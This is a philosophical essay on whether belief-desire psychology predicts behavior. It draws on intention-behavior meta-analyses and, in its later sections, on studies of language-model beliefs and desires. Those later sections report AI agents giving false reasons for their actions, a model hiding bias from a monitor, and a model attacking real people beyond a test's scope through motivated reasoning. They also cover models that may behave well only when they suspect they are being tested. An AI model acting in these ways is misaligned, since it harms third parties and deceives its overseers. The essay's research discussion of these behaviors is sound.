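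Gauker could say that the planners relied on the rule that armies wait where their intelligence reports place the enemy. But this rule holds only for commanders who trust the reports and want to fight. It also has to cover dummy boats, radio messages and agents' reports, which had little in common except the belief that the Allies hoped to produce. Once the rule includes these conditions, it looks much like the belief-desire generalization reworded.

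Experiments also test how children combine beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do. In the usual false-belief task, a character puts away something she wants, and somebody moves it while she is out of the room. A child can predict where the character will look from the simple rule that people look for things where they left them. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) used characters who want to avoid an object and have a false belief about where it is. Someone who wants to avoid a spider, and does not know that it has moved from the red box to the blue one, will open the blue box, so the simple rule gives the wrong answer. Children find these tasks much harder than the usual ones. But the characters are fictional, so the experiments show how children make predictions, not whether such predictions come true.

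Holism also makes prediction difficult. Any finite set of mental states is compatible with endlessly many future actions, as the online discussion *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* points out. A German commander who expected an attack at Calais might still have moved his troops away if he had thought Calais was not worth defending. The Allies needed some idea of which combinations of attitudes were likely, as well as the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want.

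### Predicting behavior from intentions

Gauker complained that no experiments had even tried to show that attributions of belief and desire are indispensable to reliable predictions. Social psychologists have spent decades on a related question, which is how well people's own reports of their attitudes and intentions predict what they do later. Many use Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior. In the theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude toward doing it, the social pressure they feel, and how easy or difficult they expect it to be, which Ajzen calls perceived behavioral control. Intention and perceived control then determine behavior.

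*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) combined 185 tests of the theory published through 1997. In the 63 that measured behavior later, intention and perceived control together explained 27 percent of the variance in behavior (a measure of how much people differ in what they do). Intention alone had an average correlation of 0.47 with behavior, which corresponds to 22 percent of the variance.

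These figures depend partly on how honestly people report their behavior. The theory explained 31 percent of the variance when people reported their own behavior, but only about 20 percent when researchers observed it or took it from records. Armitage and Conner mention a study of tax evasion in which attitudes correlated with what people said they had done but not with what official documents showed.

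Later figures are similar or slightly lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, summarize six meta-analyses that covered 465 studies of intention and later behavior. The average correlation was 0.42, which means that intention accounted for 18 percent of the variance in behavior. If half of a group intended to exercise next week and half of the group did, this correlation would mean that 71 percent of those who intended to exercise did so, compared with 29 percent of the others. Knowing people's intentions therefore helps to predict what they will do, but many of the predictions would be wrong.

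The studies also allow a rough comparison with induction from past behavior. People tend to do what they have done before, so a questionnaire about intentions might only measure their habits indirectly. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behavior, the correlation between intention and later behavior fell to 0.22. Hagger (2002) also found, in 72 studies of physical activity, that controlling for past behavior weakened the link. Induction therefore accounts for much of the predictive success, but not all of it. This comparison may also understate the effect of intentions. If Tom fetches a beer every evening because he wants one every evening, controlling for what he did last week removes part of the effect of his desire.

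This evidence shows that what people say about their plans contains information that their past behavior does not. It doesn't refute Gauker, because he allows predictions based on what people say, which is what a questionnaire records.

### How far can intention stand in for belief and desire?

The belief-desire generalization connects a desire and a belief with trying, whereas most of these studies connect an intention with doing, and each difference affects the result.

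By the time Tom intends to get a beer, he has usually weighed his thirst against his tiredness and his need to drive. His intention therefore already takes account of many of the exceptions that the hedge is supposed to cover, and it should predict his behavior better than his desire does. But if a man sets out for the gym and finds it closed, the studies count him as failing to act on his intention, even though he tried. This makes the generalization look less reliable than it is. Perceived control allows for some of these obstacles, but it added only 2 percent to the variance explained, perhaps because people are poor judges of how much control they have.

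The closest thing to a combined measure of belief and desire is the attitude toward an action. In the theory behind these studies, an attitude depends on the outcomes a person expects. One can write it as

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ,

where each *b* is how strongly the person believes that the action will lead to a certain outcome, and each *e* is how good or bad they consider that outcome. Armitage and Conner found a correlation of 0.50 between such sums and direct measures of attitude. According to Conner and Norman, attitudes correlate at 0.51 with intentions but only at 0.30 with behavior, which is 9 percent of the variance. When they controlled for past behavior, the second figure fell to 0.14.

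A correlation of 0.30 is low for a supposed law, but attitude questionnaires usually ask about one action at a time. Someone may sincerely rate exercise as very good and still think an evening with friends would be better. The generalization is about the action a person believes is the *best* way to get what they want, so it does not predict that this person will exercise.

Few studies have measured desire directly. Armitage and Conner found only three that used items such as "I want to perform behaviour x" to predict behavior. Together with perceived control, these desires explained 22 percent of the variance, compared with 33 percent for intentions in eight studies. The difference is in the expected direction, but three studies are too few to rely on. Wanting to do something is also different from wanting what it leads to, as with the many people who want to be fit but do not want to run.

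### Experiments that change intentions

A correlation between intentions and behavior does not show that intentions affect behavior. In *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, strengthened the treated group's intentions, and then measured behavior. Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behavior by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.36 puts the average treated person above about 64 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect.

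Later reviews found effects in the same direction. Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau reviewed 11 experiments on physical activity in 2012, and McDermott (2016) reviewed 25 on physical activity and healthy eating. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, included experiments that changed attitudes. Conner and Norman report the following results:

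| Review | What the experiments changed | Number | Change in intention or attitude (*d*) | Change in behavior (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | Intentions, various behaviors | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | Intentions, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott | Intentions, physical activity and diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Attitudes | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

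McDermott considers the experimental evidence less convincing than the correlations, because behavior changed so much less than intentions did. But given the correlations, we should expect behavior to change less than intentions. If the whole correlation of 0.47 came from intentions causing behavior, raising intentions by 0.66 would raise behavior by about 0.47 × 0.66, or 0.31. Webb and Sheeran's figure of 0.36 is slightly higher. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* rightly warns that a correlation does not show how much changing people's intentions will change their behavior, but here the two kinds of evidence agree fairly well.

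The agreement is partly luck, since the treatments did not work only through intentions. In 15 other experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, the treatments hardly changed intentions (*d* = 0.07), but behavior still rose by 0.20. A program that encourages people to exercise may also give them confidence or show them where the gym is. In Woodward's terms, such a program is not a clean intervention on intention, because it can affect behavior by another route. But experiments that produced larger changes in intention also tended to produce larger changes in behavior, with a correlation of 0.57. This correlation is better evidence that intentions matter than the average effect is.

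### What randomization can show about a hedge

These experiments test a claim with a comparative hedge. Suppose that 200 people are at home, each with a beer in the refrigerator. An experimenter chooses 100 at random and gives them salty peanuts, which make them want a beer more. If 60 of them fetch one, compared with 40 of the others, the peanuts probably made a difference. Some people in each group will have to drive, and some will get phone calls. The experimenter doesn't need to know who they are, or even that calls can distract people, because random assignment makes these factors about equally common in both groups.

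The result is only an average effect. The peanuts may have led 20 people to go to the refrigerator, or they may have led 30 to go and kept 10 others from going. The experiment also doesn't show which conditions must hold for a desire to have its effect, so it cannot replace an exclusive hedge.

Researchers look for such conditions by checking when the link between intention and behavior is stronger or weaker. Conner and Norman mention a review of physical activity that examined 144 possible factors, which gives some support to the idea that the list of exceptions is endless. In 10 of 13 tests, the link was stronger among people whose intentions stayed the same over time, and in 6 of 9, conflict with other goals weakened it. In one study, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones. People already recognize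 exceptions of this sort in Tom's case, when he has to drive or the telephone makes him forget the beer. But even a correlation of 0.60 explains only 36 percent of the variance, so excluding changes of mind still leaves the generalization far from a strict law.

The usual benchmarks for effect size don't show whether a generalization is lawlike. The statistician Jacob Cohen based them on what is typical across fields of research, calling a correlation of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. By that standard, intentions predict behavior well. The philosophical accounts of hedges also differ in what they require. On Schurz's account, most people must act on their beliefs and desires, and a correlation does not by itself show whether they do. For Woodward, a small effect can be enough if it follows reliably from changing the cause. Rupert could accept a tiny average effect, provided that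 each desire always exerts the same force.

No single figure can therefore settle the matter. Three questions are more informative: whether the effect keeps its direction across different people and actions, whether stronger desires have stronger effects, and whether known disturbances explain the failures. Research on intentions answers the first two fairly well and the third partly. These answers support a claim about what usually influences behavior, which is less than Fodor wanted but more than Gauker's alternatives provide. But the evidence is mostly about health and about intentions people report on questionnaires, so it may not apply to the quick, unspoken desires that send Tom to the refrigerator.

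### Traits, roles and situations

Even if beliefs and desires influence behavior, people may not use them much to predict it. Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, describe a movement called pluralistic folk psychology, whose members hold that people also rely on character traits, stereotypes, social roles and situations. In Heidi Maibom's example, a customer in a restaurant knows what waiters do and doesn't need to work out what this one believes or wants. Maibom thought the customer might need to consider the waiter's mind only if the waiter did something strange, such as sitting down and eating the customer's food. Similarly, one can predict that a driver will stop by seeing a red light and knowing the rules of the road.

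*Mindreading in Conversation* cites a large body of evidence that attributing beliefs is slow and taxing, which is one reason to expect such shortcuts. Beliefs are also mostly true, so knowing where things are is usually enough to predict where people will go.

Kristin Andrews, who developed the pluralist view in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), also separates prediction from explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the traditional assumption that both require the same picture of a person's mental states. Andrews thinks predictions are meant to be accurate, while explanations are meant to satisfy someone's curiosity. If she is right, people could explain nearly every action by beliefs and desires but seldom use them to predict one. Fodor's argument from predictive success would then lose much of its evidence.

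Predictions from traits may still depend on beliefs and desires. Evan Westra argues that people understand a trait as a disposition to have certain mental states. They expect a generous person to want to help others and to believe that doing favors is good. Westra also points out that we cannot predict from a trait what someone will do in a particular situation unless we know how they see it. A generous woman will walk past an injured man if she thinks he is an actor in a film. Harmen Ghijsen replies that the predictor can rely on his own view of the situation. This works as long as he and the woman see it the same way, but it fails if he knows that the man is really hurt and she does not. deAlwis (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, argues that successful prediction requires attributing motives as well as what people know or believe. That seems too strong for predictions about waiters and red lights,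 but right for predictions about the woman who mistakes an accident for a film.

The pluralists Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that people are predictable partly because they use talk of beliefs and desires to regulate one another. Someone who announces a belief is under pressure to act on it, because others will criticize them if they do not. On this view, Fodor would have turned up in Arizona partly because people who say they are coming and then stay at home damage their reputations. The generalization could still be true and support counterfactuals, but it would hold partly because people enforce it.

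### Bayesian models of how people infer beliefs and goals

In a 2017 study, Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people can work out beliefs and desires from actions. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus where food trucks park in two places, one of them hidden from view by a building. The trucks can be Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. In one case, the student can see a Korean truck but walks past it to look behind the building. She finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that she wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

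The researchers' model reaches such conclusions by Bayes's rule:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

Given an action, a combination of belief and desire is more probable the better it predicts that action and the more probable it was beforehand. Suppose that the three kinds of food are equally likely to be the student's favorite, and that she would take this path with a probability of 0.80 if she liked Mexican food best and 0.05 if she preferred either of the others. The probability that she likes Mexican food best is then 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 89 percent. The full model also infers what she believed about the hidden parking place. Its estimates of both her desires and her beliefs correlated at above 0.9 with participants' average ratings. A simpler model, in which she always knew where the trucks were, matched their ratings less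 closely.

The term P(action | belief, desire) contains a version of the belief-desire generalization. In the model, an agent usually, but not always, takes the action expected to bring the most for the least effort. This version needs no hedge, because it treats exceptions as improbable actions. The model also offers an answer to the problem of holism. Many combinations of belief and desire could lead the student past the Korean truck, but most of them are unlikely to begin with or make her path unlikely.

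These results count against the idea that people understand one another only by induction from similar cases, since few participants can have seen anyone search for a food truck this way. But the study tested only the observers. It could not test the generalization itself, that real people act as the model assumes, because the student was a cartoon figure whose movements the experimenters chose.

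## How well beliefs and desires predict what AI agents do, 2018 to 2026

Language models are useful for testing the belief-desire generalization because experimenters can put the same model into the same situation 500 times, or remove one fact from its memory and repeat the situation, neither of which they can do with a person. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it, and it can now answer questions or carry out long tasks as an agent. Experimenters can test whether it acts as the generalization predicts that something with certain beliefs and desires would, without first settling whether it really has beliefs.

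As with Tom, the test is too easy to pass if the observer infers a model's wants only from what it does.

### Any behavior fits some goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this problem a precise form. They presented the paper at a conference in 2018, and their concern was with machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a value from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's reasoning, including its mistakes. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation:

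p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Tom's trips to the refrigerator are therefore compatible with all of the following:

- Tom wants nothing, and simply does what he does.
- Tom wants to do exactly what he does, and always chooses what he wants most.
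- Tom wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, and always chooses what he wants least.
- Tom wants to go without beer, and always chooses the action that serves this goal worst.

The last description reverses both the planner and the reward in the ordinary one. If a planner p and a reward R fit Tom's behavior, so do −p and −R, because −p treats every reward as its opposite and the two minus signs cancel. Watching Tom for longer would not help the observer choose between the descriptions, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows his whole policy.

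Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler descriptions does not exclude the strange ones. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. On this measure, the mirror image adds almost no complexity. The first three descriptions are close to the simplest possible, because each consists of the policy plus a line or two, and no description that fits Tom can be much simpler than his policy. A realistic account of Tom also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is more complex than the first three descriptions.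 Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the favored description is a single character.

The result is a bigger problem for finding out what Tom really wants than for predicting what he will do. Suppose that he moves to a house where the beer is in the cellar. An observer who thinks that Tom wants beer and that he has ordinary good sense can predict that he will go to the cellar. An observer who thinks only that Tom wants to do whatever he does has to wait and see. So the first three descriptions fail at held-out prediction, which means predicting behavior that was not used to fit them. The mirror image succeeds, because a man who wants to go without beer and always makes the worst choice will also go to the cellar.

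To exclude him, the observer has to assume that people mostly choose actions that serve their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that people who agree about one another's wants must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. Davidson had said much the same about rationality. A test of the belief-desire generalization therefore needs to fix in advance how beliefs and desires may lead to actions. If the observer can adjust that connection afterwards, no result will count against the generalization.

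### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, designed a test that meets this requirement. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the question was whether a patient from a United States health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a certain player was a werewolf in an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work to eliminate the rest. In the third, it was whether one condition in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than the other.

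They asked a model for 16 answers about each case. Three were judgments of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. In four others they told the model to act if the probability was above a stated threshold, in four they offered it a bet, and in four they told it how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

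If the model acts on a belief about the patient, a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the strength of that belief, should be enough to predict all 16 answers. For the yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(yes to question *j*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0.

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for each question. The restriction on how beliefs may lead to actions is that βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make the model less likely to recommend screening. Smolin and Wilder point out that without some such restriction, a single number could encode any behavior. They fixed the scale of *z* by requiring the model's numerical probability reports to equal *z* on average. An agent that reported illness as likely and then acted as if it were unlikely, like Tom's mirror image, would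 therefore fail the test.

They estimated the constants from some of the cases and set a fifth aside. For each case set aside, they inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. They did this in both directions, predicting the 13 decisions from the three probability judgments and the judgments from the decisions.

### A patient and four bets

One of the bets wins *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point if not. Its expected value is *rz* − (1 − *z*), which is positive when *z* exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). If *r* is 4, the threshold is 20 percent. The same threshold applies if missing an ill patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, so the same belief should lead to the same choice in both versions.

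To predict such decisions, Smolin and Wilder also used a form of the equation that includes the threshold *t*:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)].

Suppose that a model's other answers about a patient point to *z* = 0.30, and that α is 0 and β is 3. These values are invented for illustration. For the bet with *r* = 4, logit(0.30) is −0.85 and logit(0.20) is −1.39. The difference is 0.54, and multiplying it by β gives 1.62, which corresponds to an 83 percent probability of accepting.

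| Points won if the patient is ill (*r*) | Threshold 1/(*r* + 1) | Predicted chance of accepting when *z* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 39% |
| 4 | 20% | 83% |
| 9 | 10% | 98% |
| 19 | 5% | 99.8% |

The equation contains no "other things being equal" clause. It allows for exceptions by giving their frequency. It predicts that the model will decline the bet with *r* = 4 in 17 out of 100 cases, so if the model declines in 60, the equation is wrong. A larger β would make exceptions rarer and bring the prediction closer to a strict rule. The researchers estimate the error rate before they look at the test cases, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether something interfered. Hempel objected to probabilistic versions of such generalizations because no theory supplies the probabilities. Here the researchers estimate them from data, though the estimates apply only to cases like those in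 the sample.

A small hedge remains, because Smolin and Wilder left out every case in which they could not read all 16 of a model's answers. This made little difference for most models, but it removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. More importantly, the hedge does not make the prediction trivial, since one can tell that an answer is unreadable without knowing whether it would have fitted the prediction.

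### What the strong and weak models did

Smolin and Wilder report two measures for nine models. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. It was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models. R² is the share of the variance in the answers that the predictions explain, and it was between 60 and 90 percent for the same models. Both measures were much lower for less capable models.

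In studies of people, intentions explain only about a fifth of the variance in later behavior. The comparison is unfair to people, however, because researchers use a questionnaire about exercise to predict what someone does weeks later in a changing world, while the models in this study answered 16 questions about one unchanging page of information.

Predicting an unfamiliar kind of decision is harder. To test this, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the three ways of posing a decision (threshold, bet and cost of mistakes) and used it to predict the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. Predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, with R² between about 0.6 and 0.8, but became much worse for weaker ones. The capable models' results are hard to explain as a collection of separate habits, such as one for bets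 and another for screening, because the equation had not been fitted to any examples of the habit it was predicting. Giving each model two hidden numbers instead of one, or replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The weaker models' decisions still tended to follow *z*, but the wording affected the point at which they switched from no to yes. Many needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that involved no bet. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest model.

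They also examined whether the belief *z* belongs to a model or to a single run of it. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two runs of the same model on the same patient can end up with different beliefs, and answers from one run predict decisions in that run better than decisions in another. Similarly, people's intentions predict their behavior better if the intentions have not changed in the meantime.

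The study tests the belief-desire generalization only on single decisions, not extended tasks. It mostly tests the belief half, because the prompts specified what the model should care about, such as points or how bad a missed diagnosis would be. Each prompt also included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model could have written down a probability estimate and then applied the stated rule. That would still be acting on a belief, as a careful doctor does, but the setting favors the generalization. The study also did not compare beliefs with another basis for prediction, such as a description of the model's character.

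### When reports and actions disagree

Other researchers have reached less favorable conclusions. Arka Pal and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models' confidence in their answers does not match their actions, and a 2026 paper on the subject by Khurram Yamin and colleagues is titled "When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another". If these findings hold generally, one cannot predict what a model will do by asking it what it believes.

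Some mismatches between a model's reports and its actions are less serious than they look. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a probability of 60 percent but declines a bet on it at odds of two to one. The model ought to accept, because the threshold for such a bet is 33 percent. But suppose it declines every such bet when it reports less than 70 percent and accepts every one when it reports more. Its reports then predict its choices perfectly, even though its threshold is not the one the payoffs imply. Such a mismatch shows that the report and the action are on different scales. It would be more serious if the model's choices bore no regular relation to its reports.

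Smolin and Wilder explain that Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions a belief must meet if an agent is acting on it, at least approximately, to get what it wants. First, a stronger belief must make the corresponding action more likely, which is the restriction on βⱼ. Second, the belief must contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses. Suppose a model gives many patients a 20 percent probability of illness and recommends screening for half of them. If that half turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model was responding to something that its supposed belief leaves out. Smolin and Wilder tested the beliefs they had inferred for such missing information, using the patients' real diagnoses, the players' real roles and the experiments' real results. For highly capable models the missing information was small, averaging below 5 percent on a scale set by how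 common the outcome was.

They also found that, for the best models, a single question asking for a numerical probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. In this setting at least, asking a model what it believes worked well for strong models and considerably worse for weak ones.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may therefore be giving its honest opinion both times.

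In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Two employees had confided in private messages that they wanted to avoid a colleague, and their agents could read the messages. Nobody told the agents to act on this wish, but 135 out of 140 agents running on openly available models did so. When others asked for their reasons, 107 of the 135 either made false claims about schedules or skills or offered a true consideration that was not their actual reason. An observer who knew what the employee wanted could have predicted the agents' actions well, but would often have misunderstood why they acted if they relied on the agents' own explanations.

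### What do language models want?

The desire in that experiment belonged to the employee. It is harder to establish that a model has desires of its own. In a 2025 paper called *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of values that would account for the choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

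Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average value of 0, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The variances allow for inconsistent choices, much as the error term does for beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues found that such values fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

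Critics doubted that these choices reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the values language models express in surveys shift with the format of the questions, and that narrow experiments can therefore mislead. Forced choices can also hide indifference, because someone who doesn't care which of two things happens still has to pick one. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a model can choose consistently within one format and differently in another, as the weaker models did with bets. But if the values change with the format, they will not predict what the model does when it carries out tasks instead of answering surveys.

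A model may consistently bring about a result without wanting it. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. In one of their machine learning examples, a model that summarized loan applications was rewarded in training for favoring certain nationalities and penalized for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. A desire to favor some applicants and a belief that a monitor was reading the summaries could explain this, but a simple reflex to use harsher words about the other nationalities would have produced the same summaries.

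The two explanations predict different behavior in new situations. If the model was concealing its bias on purpose, it should stop when it learns that nobody is monitoring it, while a reflex would continue. Smith and colleagues recommend tests like this, where the experimenter changes what the model has reason to believe and observes what it does. They warn that the results are often hard to interpret, partly because a model may think the scenario is fiction and be playing a role in it.

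Researchers can test such methods on simulated agents whose beliefs and desires are known. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, such as shops, according to fixed preferences and to beliefs, some of them false, about which places are open. A neural network learned to infer these preferences and beliefs from the pedestrians' routes and to predict where they were going. Although it could base its predictions only on its estimates of their beliefs and desires and the route so far, it did about as well as a similar network without this restriction. It could also be used to answer "what if" questions. When the researchers gave the network the information that a pedestrian believed a place was closed, it assigned that place a lower probability. But they had programmed the pedestrians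 to act on beliefs and desires, which nobody has done with a language model.

### Telling a model that its target was real

In the summer of 2026, an accident let researchers try to change a model's belief in a case that mattered. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models did in a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

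While it was doing this, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. This suggests that the model wanted to complete its task without hurting anyone and believed that its target was not a person. If that explanation is right, the model should stop when it learns that the target is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. They started the model from a summary of its earlier work, of the kind agents commonly rely on in long tasks. Up to 16 changes to the summary suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The researchers then let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the maintainer in others.

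After about four of the 16 changes, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But even with all 16 changes, it still attacked in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. Attacks fell to three runs in 25 only when the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack.

### Refutation or excuse?

Anyone who inferred from the model's answers that the 16 changes alone would stop it would have been wrong in every run that the researchers observed. A defender of the belief-desire generalization can still explain the result in at least three ways:

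- The model believed that the target was real but wanted to complete its task more than it wanted to avoid harm.
- It did not believe this while it was working, whatever it answered when asked.
- It took the new information to be part of the simulation.

Each of these would protect the generalization, and the first is the excuse always available when Tom stays on the sofa. But they are not all empty, because Järviniemi and colleagues collected other evidence that bears on them.

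A strong desire to complete the task would explain both the attacks and the reasons Mythos 5 gave for holding back. In a separate evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, it attempted an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs. When it held back, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, whereas several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The effect of the explicit instruction not to attack also fits this explanation, since the instruction changed what the model could regard as completing the task properly.

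There is also evidence that the model's belief while working differed from its answers. In its reasoning during the task, it often treated the target as staged, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues considered clearly invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. In other runs, the models attacked without considering whether anyone might be harmed, much as Tom forgets the beer when the telephone rings.

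If this second explanation is right, the replay changed the belief that the model expressed when questioned, but perhaps not the one that guided its action. The questions and the continued task were also separate runs, and Smolin and Wilder had found that separate runs of one model can differ in what they believe. That can explain some disagreement between answers and actions, but hardly a gap this large and consistent.

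The third explanation is the hardest to assess, because the replay really was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left out one model, GPT-6 Astra, because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They thought such awareness did not undermine their main findings about Mythos 5.

The experiment therefore refutes the combined claim that Mythos 5 cared enough about real people to stop, believed what it said about them, and acted accordingly. It does not show which of the three parts to give up. A defender of folk psychology who chooses one only after seeing the result has to derive a further prediction from that choice for it to count as an explanation rather than an excuse. For instance, if the attacks depend on what the model believes while working, they should become rare in runs where its reasoning consistently treats the target as a real person. If its desire to finish is stronger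 than its concern for people, they should continue in those runs too.

Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a model's training to avoid harm may carry over better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks. That would also explain why beliefs predicted actions so well in the study of patients and werewolves, where every action was the answer to a direct question.

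Newer models from Anthropic behaved better. In the evaluation with 100 scenarios, Opus 5.5 never attempted an attack, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs. But these models also suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in 2 percent of runs. They may want to avoid harming people, or they may want to pass a test they believe they are taking. Both explanations predict good behavior as long as the model thinks it is being tested, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to observe what it does when it is convinced that it is not being tested.

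## Personas and policies as alternative ways to predict AI agents

One can predict what Tom will do in the evening without mentioning what he wants or believes. A friend might say that Tom will stay on the sofa because he is lazy. A lodger who has kept count might say that he goes to the refrigerator four evenings out of five. AI agents can be predicted in both ways. A persona description treats an agent as a character with traits, such as helpfulness or caution, and predicts that it will act as such a character would. A policy description treats the agent as a mapping from situations to actions and does not have to specify what produces those actions.

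The word "policy" has two senses here. Armstrong and Mindermann used it for the mapping, which researchers can estimate by recording what an agent does. It can also mean a written set of rules for how developers want a model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. If an agent does something unexpected, the estimated policy was wrong about it, but a written policy may still be correct as a rule, because the agent may have broken it.

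A persona description of an AI agent, like "Tom is lazy," states a tendency, so it has exceptions. A policy that mapped every situation to an action would have none, but nobody can list every situation an agent might meet. Researchers have to fit the mapping to a sample of situations and extend it to new ones, where it may fail.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a detailed account of AI assistants as characters. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, and to do this well it has to model the people in the text. In one of their examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. In a later phase called post-training, developers adjust the model's answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On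 the persona selection model, this mainly refines the Assistant character, whose traits then largely determine how the AI system behaves.

The story about David shows how much this account overlaps with the belief-desire generalization. His lukewarm reference makes sense because he wants the job and believes a better reference would help Linda get it. Marks and colleagues count beliefs and goals among the Assistant's characteristics, along with its personality and sense of humor. A persona description adds a claim about which beliefs, goals and traits go together, based on the people and fictional characters in the training text.

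In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also led it to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Learning only to answer programming requests with bad code would not explain this. According to Marks and colleagues, the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably malicious, and malicious people do other harmful things too.

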